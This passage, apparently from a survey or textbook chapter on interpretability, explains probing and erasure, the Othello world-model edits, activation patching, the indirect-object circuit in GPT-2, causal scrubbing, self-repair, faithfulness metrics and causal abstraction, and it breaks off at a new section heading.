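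so *w* · *h*′ = 0, and a probe that looks only along *w* finds nothing. Other directions may still carry the property, so they trained a new probe on what was left, removed its directions too, and continued until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the activations to BERT's final step, which predicts the word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

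| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After erasing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
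| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could read phrase starts well from BERT's activations, but erasing that information did not harm BERT's predictions. Erasing information about parts of speech harmed them far more than removing random directions did. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because erasing them removed 738 of the activations' 768 dimensions, and removing almost any 738 ruins the predictions.

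The finding about phrases comes from a narrow test. BERT could see the word it had to predict, which explains its 94% accuracy. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than erasing random directions did (to 57.5%). In both tests, the researchers erased the information only after the last layer. Erasing it in the middle of the network had a larger effect, so BERT may use phrase boundaries early and no longer need them at the end.

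Erasure removes only what a linear probe can find, so it can miss a property that the network uses. Elazar and colleagues sometimes found a property easier to read in later layers than in the layer where they had just erased it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) similarly warns in its subtitle that removing a single direction "is not a necessity test".

Erasure can also make a property look more important than it is. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can rely on a correlate just as the cat detector can, and erasing the directions it uses then removes the correlate. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving BERT the erased labels back and retraining its final step. Word accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing the relations had removed other information too.

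The disturbance itself may also do damage. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing a brain region stopped the birds' song at once, while permanent damage to the same region caused problems that the birds recovered from. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions that could produce the song.

### A board inside a network that saw only moves

Changing a property to a different value is often more informative than erasing it, because researchers can predict what the new output should be. The best-known example uses the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so a move can alter squares far from the new disc.

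Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves in *Emergent World Representations*. Its input was a list of moves such as "C5, D6", with a separate symbol for each of the 60 playable squares. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. The trained network's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorising, they trained another network on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02% on a test set that included such games.

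This showed that the network could follow the rules in new games, but not how. Li and colleagues next trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, while the best nonlinear probe was wrong on 1.7%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe might itself have computed the board. Li and colleagues had a partial answer. The same kind of probe was wrong on more than 25% of squares when they applied it to an untrained network, so training had at least made the board much easier to work out.

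To find out whether the network used the board, the researchers gradually changed the activations until the probe reported one disc as having the opposite colour. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. The network's predictions without the edit contained 2.68 errors when compared with the same altered board. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors against 2.59), so the network could not have been recalling similar positions from training. This is much stronger evidence that the network uses the board than the probes alone provide, because the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

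Li and colleagues had trained linear probes to identify each disc's colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead trained them to identify whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. Black moves on odd-numbered turns, so a disc is black if it is "mine" on an odd turn or "yours" on an even one. The linear probes for colour had failed because a weighted sum can't express that combination. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher has described the property in terms the network doesn't use.

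A linear probe can compute very little, so the simpler encoding largely answers the worry that the probe, rather than the network, computed the board. The encoding also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a single direction to the activations at each layer, with 0.10 errors per position, and could make the network treat an occupied square as empty, with 0.02 errors per position.

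From about the middle of the game, the network often represented the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing its representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game, so it seems to use the board alongside some quicker method. When few empty squares are left, most of them are legal moves, and the network may not need the whole board to find them.

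### Many local rules

A person would normally work out the board by replaying the game one move at a time. Nanda and colleagues point out that this network can't, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier finding about one of its units, which roughly follows this rule: if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is often right, but it doesn't check who owned the discs on B4 and C4, so other units have to correct it when it is wrong.

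Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each unit, they used a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the squares, to predict the unit's activation from the board. In layer 5, these trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 units. Many of the rules concern a pattern that makes a particular move legal, such as a diagonal line of the opponent's discs ending at the square being played.

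The researchers switched off the units for a given pattern to test whether the network used them. For squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 7.9% of positions where a different pattern did. The units therefore seem to do what their rules describe, but in most positions something else kept the move's probability from falling that far.

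The network can use local rules and still have a board. The edits show that it uses the board to choose moves, and the rules describe how it fills in the board and reads moves from it. But the rules make it less certain that the board will be right in unusual positions, because each rule covers only a few squares and may depend on others to correct it. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves grows during the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58. Nanda and colleagues' probes also became less accurate in late positions.

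The training games matter too. Cao and colleagues cite a finding by Vafa and colleagues that a version of the Othello network trained on championship games can predict a move after one sequence and reject it after another that leads to the same board. They take this as evidence that even when a network has mostly memorised patterns in the games, it can predict legal moves and a probe can read the board from it, both almost perfectly. But the championship version that Li and colleagues trained was far from perfect on both measures. Its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time, and their best probe misread 9.4% of the squares.

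### Where drains appear in a chest X-ray model

Pedersen and colleagues' probes of MedCLIP provide much weaker evidence than the Othello edits, because the researchers read the activations without changing them. They attached 17 linear probes at successive depths of the part of the model that processes images, and trained all of them to detect the disease rather than drains or scanners. To look for shortcuts, they compared the probes' confidence between groups of patients, measuring confidence as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5.

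For pneumothorax, confidence stayed low in all groups up to the 13th of the model's 16 blocks of layers. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with the disease and stayed below 0.25 for those without it. Among patients without pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a drain. Pedersen and colleagues compare this with an experiment by Boland and colleagues that planted artificial shortcuts in images. In that experiment, small, localised marks affected the probes in later layers, while noise spread over the whole image affected them earlier. A drain is a localised object, so its late appearance fits this pattern.

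The researchers expected differences between X-ray machines to appear early, because a machine can affect the whole image. In a Spanish collection, confidence for pneumothorax did jump at the third block. But only four test images from one manufacturer's machines showed a pneumothorax, and that manufacturer's images also had a localised mark, a letter "R" in the corner. For enlarged hearts, which had many more cases, the curves for the two manufacturers hardly differed.

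These results don't establish where in the network drains become detectable. A probe trained to detect drains would measure that directly, and it might succeed well before block 13. The measure of confidence also ignores direction, since predicted probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 both count as a confidence of 0.4. The higher confidence for patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax could therefore come from false alarms or from more confident correct predictions.

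Even if the probes rely on drains, MedCLIP's own answers might not. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and trained the probes on new images in which drains often accompany pneumothorax, so the probes could have learned the shortcut from those images. The difference matters less to a hospital that uses the last probe as its pneumothorax detector, because it has to verify the probe along with the model. The hospital could test the combined system by erasing the directions that encode drains and checking whether this changes the pneumothorax scores more than erasing the same number of random directions does. It would need better drain labels than Pedersen and colleagues had, since a probe trained on wrong labels could lead it to erase the wrong directions.

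## Finding the components that produce an answer

Erasing a property is one kind of intervention, a deliberate change to a network's activations during a run. Researchers can also intervene on components, such as single attention heads, without training a probe. This lets them search for the parts that produce an answer without first guessing which properties those parts represent. Ablation removes a component's contribution or replaces it with an average. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input.

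Activation patching takes three runs, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) explain in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. First, researchers run the network on "The Eiffel Tower is in", where the correct next word is "Paris", and save its activations. Second, they run it on "The Colosseum is in", where the correct next word is "Rome". Third, they run it on the Colosseum sentence again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that component carries information the network uses to produce the city. Repeating the third run for every component shows which ones affect the answer.

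To test the cat detector, a researcher could photograph the same room in lamplight and in daylight, then patch a component's activations from the run on one picture into the run on the other. Only the lighting differs, so if the patch changed the answer, it would show that lighting affects the answer through that component.

### What to substitute and what to measure

Suppose a component's activation is close to 5 on every input, and later layers only work if it stays there. Setting the activation to zero (zero ablation) would break the network, although the component carries no information about the input. Replacing it with its average (mean ablation) would change almost nothing. Zero ablation therefore tests whether the network depends on the component at all, while mean ablation tests whether it depends on how the activation varies between inputs. Resample ablation replaces the activation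 with the component's activation on another input, often a random one. This also removes the link to the current input, but it uses a value that the component really produces, which an average may not be.

Patching requires choosing a second input. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the key word, as in the Colosseum example, with adding random noise to it when looking for the layers in which a larger version of the language model GPT-2 retrieves facts. The middle layers stood out two to five times as strongly with noise as with swapped words. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping, because noise gives the network inputs unlike anything in its training and may disrupt the mechanism being studied.

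The measure of success matters too. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. In the Colosseum run, the probability of "Paris" is already near zero, so patching in a component that counts against "Paris" can hardly lower it. The logit difference, which is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", can still fall. Researchers often report the share of this difference that a patch restores:

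(*D*patched − *D*corrupted) / (*D*clean − *D*corrupted)

If the difference is 4 in the Eiffel Tower run, −4 in the Colosseum run and 0 after the patch, the patch has closed half of the gap between the two runs.

The result also depends on whether the researcher restores information or removes it. If either of two components is enough to produce the right answer, restoring one in a failing run brings the answer back, but removing one from a working run doesn't change the answer.

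### A circuit that picks the right name

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes such sentences. The test sentences used 15 templates filled with random names, and the two names could appear in either order, so a rule like "choose the second name" would not work. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score (logit) than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

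That figure is based on comparing only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy for the same network on this task, probably because it counts an answer as correct only if the right name is the most likely of all possible next words.

Wang and colleagues looked for a circuit, a subset of the network's components that produces the behaviour. They started from the output and worked backwards. They replaced each head's activation with its activation on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and held all the other heads at their original activations so that the change could reach the output only directly. This variant is called path patching. A few heads in the last layers had a large effect. They then used the same method to find the heads that influence those heads, and so on, and ended up with 26 heads in seven groups.

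| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first "John", which gives the same signal by another route |
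| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the last word, use this signal to turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its score in the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to the remaining name and lower its score |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Raise the right name's score if the name movers are missing |

Together, these heads find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. The negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the network from being too confident when it is wrong.

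The account leaves out the feed-forward layers between the attention layers. Removing any one of them except the first had little effect on performance, but removing all of them after the first made the network unable to do the task.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. *F*(*M*) is the average logit difference of the whole network, and *F*(*C*) is the same average when mean ablation removes every head outside the circuit *C*. They computed the means from sentences with three unrelated names, so the ablated heads could still signal that a name should come next, but not which one.

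A faithful circuit does about as well as the network, so the difference between their scores, |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|, should be small. The difference was 0.46, which means the circuit kept 87% of the network's score.

A faithful circuit can still miss half the mechanism. If a network has two copies of a circuit and either is enough, a researcher who finds one copy will get a perfect faithfulness score. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the network to stay alike when both lose the same heads. For every set of heads *K* in the circuit,

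|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small. In the example, removing the copy that the researcher found leaves the circuit with nothing, while the network carries on with the other copy. There are too many sets to try them all. The difference was small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the worst sets, adding one head at a time, the difference reached 3.09, close to the network's entire score of 3.56. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and nobody has a good explanation for them.

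Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter, at least when some set of the other heads is removed. All 26 heads passed, but the smallest effects were only about 1% of the original logit difference. Other published circuits also seem to contain unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* found two that matched the network almost as well after 20% of their connections were removed.

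Faithfulness was the weakest of the three tests. A 13-head circuit that left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and three less clear-cut heads was about as faithful as the full circuit, but removing random sets of heads or whole groups of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

The circuit is more believable because Wang and colleagues used it to predict a failure. If the network picks the name that appears only once, repeating that name should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink. The network then scored the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

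In the original templates, the name of the person who receives the drink is always the one that appears only once. If the intended function is to find the recipient, appearing once is a correlate of being the recipient, and the circuit implements a shortcut. The network still gets most of the altered sentences right, so it may use other information, or the extra mention may only weaken the signal.

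### Testing a whole hypothesis by causal scrubbing

A circuit diagram usually comes with claims about what each part represents, and mean ablation of everything outside the circuit doesn't test those claims. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a method that does. The researcher writes down a hypothesis about which components matter and what each one computes. If the hypothesis is right, many activations should be interchangeable, so a program exchanges them all at once and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

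In Redwood Research's example, a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, C does nothing relevant, and a later component D computes whether either check succeeded. If the input is (5, 6, 7), the program may replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. It may take B's activation from any input whose second number is greater than 3, and C's from any input. The program works back from the output to the inputs, choosing at random among the replacements that the hypothesis permits.

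The standard account of induction heads in language models is one hypothesis that failed this test. After a text about "Mr. Dursley", a model that reads "Mrs. Durs" should continue with "ley". According to this account, a previous token head has marked the first "ley" as coming after "urs". At the second "urs", the induction head finds the token with that mark and copies it to the output.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account on a model with two attention layers. The researchers measured the loss, the quantity that training reduces, on text where such copying tends to help. The loss was 0.160 for the intact model and 0.213 when the induction heads received a different text, so the heads lowered the loss by 0.053. When the researchers made every replacement that the account permits, only 35% of that benefit remained.

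The researchers tested each part of the account separately. Restricting what the head copied to the word itself preserved 90% of the benefit, and restricting the marks it searched among to those of the previous token head preserved 79%. The weakest part was the claim that the head searches only for the current word, since imposing that restriction preserved only 51%. The researchers then allowed the head to match the last three words instead of one, and to use information from other heads in the first layer, including some that attend to earlier copies of the same word. This revised hypothesis preserved 86%, which suggests that the original account was broadly right but left out much of the information the heads use.

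Variengien, one of the researchers who found the indirect-object circuit, later applied causal scrubbing to it as well. 50% of the logit difference remained in one version of the test and 22% in a stricter one, compared with the earlier faithfulness score of 87%. According to Variengien, the scores are lower because causal scrubbing resamples activations, which does more damage here than averaging them, and because it restricts the individual paths between heads, not just the heads. The results made Variengien less confident in the circuit, but not enough to seriously doubt the main claims about it.

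A score of 35% or 50% is hard to judge. A researcher who helped develop the method wrote a few months later that they had wrongly thought they knew how to interpret these numbers. Redwood Research also tested a network that checks whether brackets are balanced. Its most detailed hypothesis preserved 72% of the performance, but the loss was 1.22, while a program that ignored the brackets and always gave the same probability would have had a loss of 0.573. The network with the replaced activations was still very confident, so its mistakes added a lot to the loss. The same researcher suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the network fail, and the indirect-object circuit passes that kind of test.

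A more basic limitation of causal scrubbing is that it can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. If every cat in a collection were in lamplight and no other picture were, the hypotheses "this component detects cats" and "this component detects lamplight" would permit the same replacements and so get the same score. If the features only mostly coincide, the wrong hypothesis can still score well. Designers need photographs of cats in daylight for this test, as they do for a test of the outputs.

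### When other components compensate

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. They removed all three name movers at once, expecting the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. If they had relied on that ablation alone, they might have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

This compensation, known as self-repair, is common. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found it across the kind of text models train on, even when only one head was removed, though the repair was imperfect and its extent varied. Possibly 30% of it comes from layer normalization, a step that rescales the activations to a standard size. Removing one head's output can make the total smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. Some units also normally erase part of what earlier components contribute, so they erase less when one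 of those components is removed.

Self-repair makes a negative ablation result hard to interpret. Researchers can reduce this problem with path patching, the method first used to find the name movers, which holds the other heads at their original activations so they can't compensate. Researchers can also remove several suspected components together, or restore a component in a corrupted run instead of removing it from a clean one. A positive result can also mislead, because an ablation can disturb other parts that would have worked on their own, as in the songbird experiments that Hu and colleagues cite.

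### Scores that change with the method

The same circuit can get very different scores depending on how it is tested. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) used several reasonable methods to retest the indirect-object circuit, which had originally scored 87%. Some scores were below 0%, meaning that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one. Others were above 100%, meaning that it separated the names more strongly than the whole network did.

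Ablating the connections outside the circuit instead of the heads raised the score considerably. The version that ablated connections and accounted for the word positions named in the circuit matched the original hypothesis best, and its median score was well above 100%. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, and averaging over more sentences raised the score.

The circuit's score even depended on whether the results were combined across sentences before or after dividing. Suppose the network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, while the circuit's are 2 and 2. Adding first gives the circuit 4 out of 5, or 80%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues added first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by dividing first.

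Some of these disagreements arise because the methods test different things. Zero ablation also removes whatever makes the network output a name, so a circuit has to include that part to pass. Mean ablation leaves that part in place and tests only the choice between names. To check that this explains real differences, Miller and colleagues used tiny networks that other researchers had built directly from known programs. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to recover the correct circuit only partly, but that circuit had been defined assuming zero ablation, while the methods assumed resampling. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by resampling and had all three methods work with connections, each method recovered it perfectly.

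A researcher can defend a faithfulness score by stating exactly which task the circuit is meant to do. Stating the task doesn't explain why scores vary between sentences under a single method, where a few reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit that is far too strong on some sentences and far too weak on others can match the network on average without describing what the network does on either group. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average.

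Zhang and Nanda found similar disagreements about which heads to include. When they measured probability and swapped the names, patching single heads detected three of the four S-inhibition heads and one of the three name movers. When they added noise instead, patching detected two of the S-inhibition heads and none of the name movers. Noise also made one duplicate token head that normally helps the answer appear to harm it. Every head that either method detected was in the published circuit, so the main risk here was overlooking parts of it.

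The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, is a common test for methods that find circuits. It includes the indirect-object task, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Each method proposes circuits of different sizes or ranks the components by importance. The benchmark plots faithfulness against circuit size and scores the area under the curve, so a method can't score well just by including most of the network. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Combining the results of several methods worked particularly well, as did leaving out components whose contribution was unstable. This suggests that some of what a single method finds is noise. Because the benchmark ranks methods by faithfulness, a high rank doesn't establish that a circuit is complete or that anyone knows what its parts do. It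 also doesn't guarantee anything about untested inputs, though separate work on circuits with formal guarantees aims to do so.

### What a component does

Suppose removing a component of the cat detector makes the detector miss half the cats. The component might detect ears or lamplight, or it might keep the activations at a size that later layers can handle. Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a component is causally relevant and showing what role it plays. To establish the role, they recommend stating what the component is thought to do, then finding an intervention for which rival accounts predict different results.

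Wang and colleagues did this for the S-inhibition heads. These heads steer the name movers away from "John", but they could do so by passing on the name itself or the position of its first mention. The researchers patched in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. Some had the two names in swapped positions, which reversed the position signal. In others, John and Mary traded roles, and in others again the names were random. The average logit difference was 3.55 with both signals intact. It fell to 1.77 when only the name signal pointed the wrong way, and to −0.99 when only the position signal did. With both reversed it was −3.16, so the network chose "John" almost as strongly as it had chosen "Mary". A simple formula fits all the results fairly well:

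logit difference ≈ 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*

Here *p* is 1 if the position signal is original and −1 if it is reversed. The name signal *t* is 1 if original, −1 if reversed and 0 if it concerns an unrelated name. The heads therefore use both signals, and position has the larger effect. An ablation could have shown that the heads matter, but not which signals they use or how much each one counts.

Hu and colleagues include this distinction among their principles for inferring mechanisms. They also ask researchers to separate the information a network contains from the information it uses, and to consider how much a finding depends on how it was measured, which is the problem Miller and colleagues ran into. Another principle is to treat the choice of what to study (such as single units, heads or patterns across many units) as a hypothesis.

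Once researchers know what each component does, they still have to work out how the components depend on each other. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice that had to wait before making a movement. Activity in both halves of a brain region predicted the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, the activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the wait ended. Apparently each half could maintain the movement plan and restore it in the other, which experiments on only one half would not have revealed.

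Researchers should check which parts of an explanation still hold under other conditions. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that an algorithm can stay roughly the same during training and across models of different sizes while the attention heads that carry it out change. Verifying one version of a network therefore doesn't show that the same heads do the same job in the next.

### Attention heads that read the text on an X-ray

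Text printed in the corner of an X-ray, such as a hospital label, could serve as a shortcut, as the side markers did for the COVID-19 detectors. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) searched for the components responsible by examining all 144 attention heads of a widely used image network trained on ordinary photographs. On the first chest X-ray they tried, one head in the eighth layer put 34.6% of its attention on a single small patch that contained the corner text.

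They counted the head as attending to the corner if its average attention there was more than twice its average attention to the middle of the picture, where the lungs are. The head met this criterion in 123 of 200 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection (62%) and in 79% of 200 images from the NIH collection. To check that the text in the corner was the cause, they painted over it with texture from the surrounding tissue. The head's attention to the lungs then rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in the 123 images and hardly changed in the others.

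They then removed the head from a version of the network trained to diagnose chest X-rays. If the diagnoses depended on the head's response to the text, the diagnoses for the 123 images should have changed more than those for the other images.

| Heads removed | Diagnosis changed, head attends to corner | Diagnosis changed, other images | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Three | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

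Neither *p*-value indicates a reliable difference between the two groups of images. Removing the one head from another X-ray classifier gave a similar result. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the text redundantly, so other components make up for the missing heads. They also conclude that testing the outputs can't detect the shortcut.

The experiment doesn't establish that, though self-repair makes it possible. Painting over the text changed where the head attended, but the researchers did not report whether it changed any diagnosis. The head could respond to the text without the diagnosis depending on it. The head already attended to corners before the network had trained on any X-rays, so it may just respond to sharp contrast, as it might in an ordinary photograph. Further training on 200 X-rays left this behavior almost unchanged, but that doesn't show that the network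 had learned to use the text for diagnosis.

Painting over the text and recording the diagnosis would help show whether the network uses the text. If the diagnoses changed more than they did after similar edits elsewhere in the picture, the network would be using the text, and a test of its outputs would have detected the shortcut after all. Researchers could then patch groups of heads between the original and edited images to find which ones carry the effect. If the diagnoses stayed the same even after researchers swapped in text from a hospital with a different disease rate, there would be little reason to think these heads carry a shortcut.

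## Matching a network to an algorithm

To predict how a network will handle new inputs, designers need to know more than which components make up a circuit. They want to establish that the network runs an algorithm they understand. A network that adds numbers the way children learn to at school should also add numbers nobody has tested it on, but one that has only memorised common sums may not.

Causal abstraction offers a way to test whether a network implements a simpler algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if both respond alike to corresponding interventions. Researchers pick an intermediate variable in the algorithm, find where the network seems to store it, change both in the same way and compare the outputs. Unlike in causal scrubbing, many of these changes should alter the output, and the network's new output should match the algorithm's.

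### Moving a carry from one sum to another

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the sums 27 + 64 and 18 + 11 as an example. To add 27 and 64, a schoolchild adds 7 and 4 to get 11, writes down 1 and carries 1, then adds 2, 6 and the carry to get 9, so the answer is 91. In 18 + 11, the last digits add up to 9, so the carry is 0. If someone overwrites the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, the tens digit becomes 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 and the answer must be 81.

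Neither sum equals 81, so a network that gives 81 after the corresponding swap can't just be repeating one of the two answers. Taking the carry from 35 + 17 instead should make no difference, because 5 + 7 also produces a carry of 1.

Call the input being worked out the base, *b*, and the input that supplies the carry the source, *s*. Let *v*(*x*) be the value of the variable for input *x*, and let *g*(*x*, *v*) be the algorithm's output when the variable has the value *v*. The algorithm's answer after the swap is then

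*g*(*b*, *v*(*s*))

To make the same swap in a network, researchers have to know where the network keeps the carry. It could be spread over thousands of activations that also hold other information. They therefore use an alignment map, φ, which translates the list of activations *h* at one layer into a new list of the same length, in which certain entries stand for the variable. The translation has to be reversible. The researchers translate the activations for both inputs, replace the variable's entries in φ(*h*(*b*)) with those from φ(*h*(*s*)), and translate the mixed list *m* back into activations. The network continues from there and produces an output, *N*(φ⁻¹(*m*)). The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under this map if

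*N*(φ⁻¹(*m*)) = *g*(*b*, *v*(*s*))

for every base and source. If the algorithm has several variables, each needs its own group of entries, and the equation also has to hold when researchers swap more than one variable at once. Stricter versions of the definition cover values that no input would produce, but researchers rarely test those.

They can't usually test every base and source either. There are 8,100 ways to choose two two-digit numbers, which already makes about 66 million combinations of base and source. So they report the share of sampled combinations for which the equation holds, called the interchange-intervention accuracy:

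IIA = (1/*n*) Σᵢ **1**[*N*(φ⁻¹(*mᵢ*)) = *g*(*bᵢ*, *v*(*sᵢ*))]

Here **1**[…] is 1 if the two sides are equal and 0 if they aren't. The score needs a baseline, because an intervention that does nothing scores 50% if the network can add and the base and source have the same carry in half of the test pairs.

A single average can also hide where a match fails. A score of 90% could mean occasional errors across all inputs, or complete failure on sums that contain a zero. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes sorting the inputs into groups by whether their values can be interchanged successfully, and training a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. Researchers can then use the failures to improve the algorithm.

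### Searching for the variable

Researchers rarely know in advance which entries hold a variable, so they let a search find the map. The standard method is distributed alignment search, by Geiger and colleagues. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe how it works. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many entries the variable may occupy. Starting from an arbitrary map, a program makes many swaps and adjusts the map to reduce

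*L*(φ) = −Σᵢ log *p*(*g*(*bᵢ*, *v*(*sᵢ*)) | φ⁻¹(*mᵢ*))

where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the algorithm's answer after the swap. The network's own weights stay fixed. Afterwards, the researcher measures the interchange-intervention accuracy on new pairs.

In the original method, the map is a rotation, φ(*h*) = *Wh*, where *W* is a matrix that preserves lengths and angles. Each entry of the new list then measures how far the activations extend in one direction. The method searches for a direction along which swapping values produces the answers the algorithm would give.

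This creates a problem similar to the one with probes, because a search trained to produce the algorithm's answers might find a way to produce them that the network doesn't use.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues repeated one of the original experiments and showed how much the results depend on the map. A small three-layer network received two pairs of short lists of numbers and had to decide whether the lists were equal within both pairs or within neither. One natural algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the two answers. With rotations, this algorithm matched the network much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network handles the two equalities. With more flexible, nonlinear maps, the match was almost perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where this happens.

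### Any network can match any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions. The inputs must be countable, as texts and digital photographs are. Different inputs must always produce different activations at every layer. For every layer and every possible output, some setting of that layer's activations must produce that output. The network must also have enough units, in a suitable order, to hold all the algorithm's variables.

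These assumptions are mild. The researchers show that transformers with random weights almost certainly give every input its own activations, as long as the arithmetic is exact. Language models could in theory be unable to produce certain outputs, but this seems rare in practice.

The assumptions also suggest why the theorem holds. If no two inputs share the same activations, the activations identify the input, and an unrestricted map can use them to index a lookup table. For each combination of base and source, the map can look up the algorithm's answer and translate the mixed list into activations that make the network produce it. The network only has to turn those activations into an output.

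The theorem guarantees that such a map exists but not that a search could find it with limited data. Sutter, Minder and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as maps. Their most complex map was more than 80% accurate even when the small network from the equality task had random weights.

They also used the indirect-object task, in which a language model has to name the person who receives something. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB ("Ann and Bob … Ann gave it to") or ABBA ("Ann and Bob … Bob gave it to"). It answers Bob in the first case and Ann in the second. They tried to match it to models with 31 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of language models released for research. The match was 100% accurate for untrained models of every size. These models have random weights and can't do the task,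 so they don't meet the theorem's condition that the network solves it. A perfect score here therefore doesn't show that the model runs the algorithm.

The rotations gave more believable results. The largest of the Pythia models began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A complex map matched it almost perfectly at every stage of training, while a rotation did so only once the model was fully trained, and the rotation's score roughly followed the model's own performance. The researchers admit that they can't formally justify the intuition that this makes rotations more trustworthy. The rotation also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that it too had learned part of the task.

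In practice, nonlinear maps don't match every algorithm to a network. In the equality task, the researchers also tried an algorithm that first copies the whole first list, and its accuracy stayed around 50% with every type of map. Further experiments suggested that the map was too small. So an algorithm can fail to match when the map's size is limited, but it may fail only because the map is too small, and nobody has a principled way of choosing the right size.

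### Several algorithms for one network

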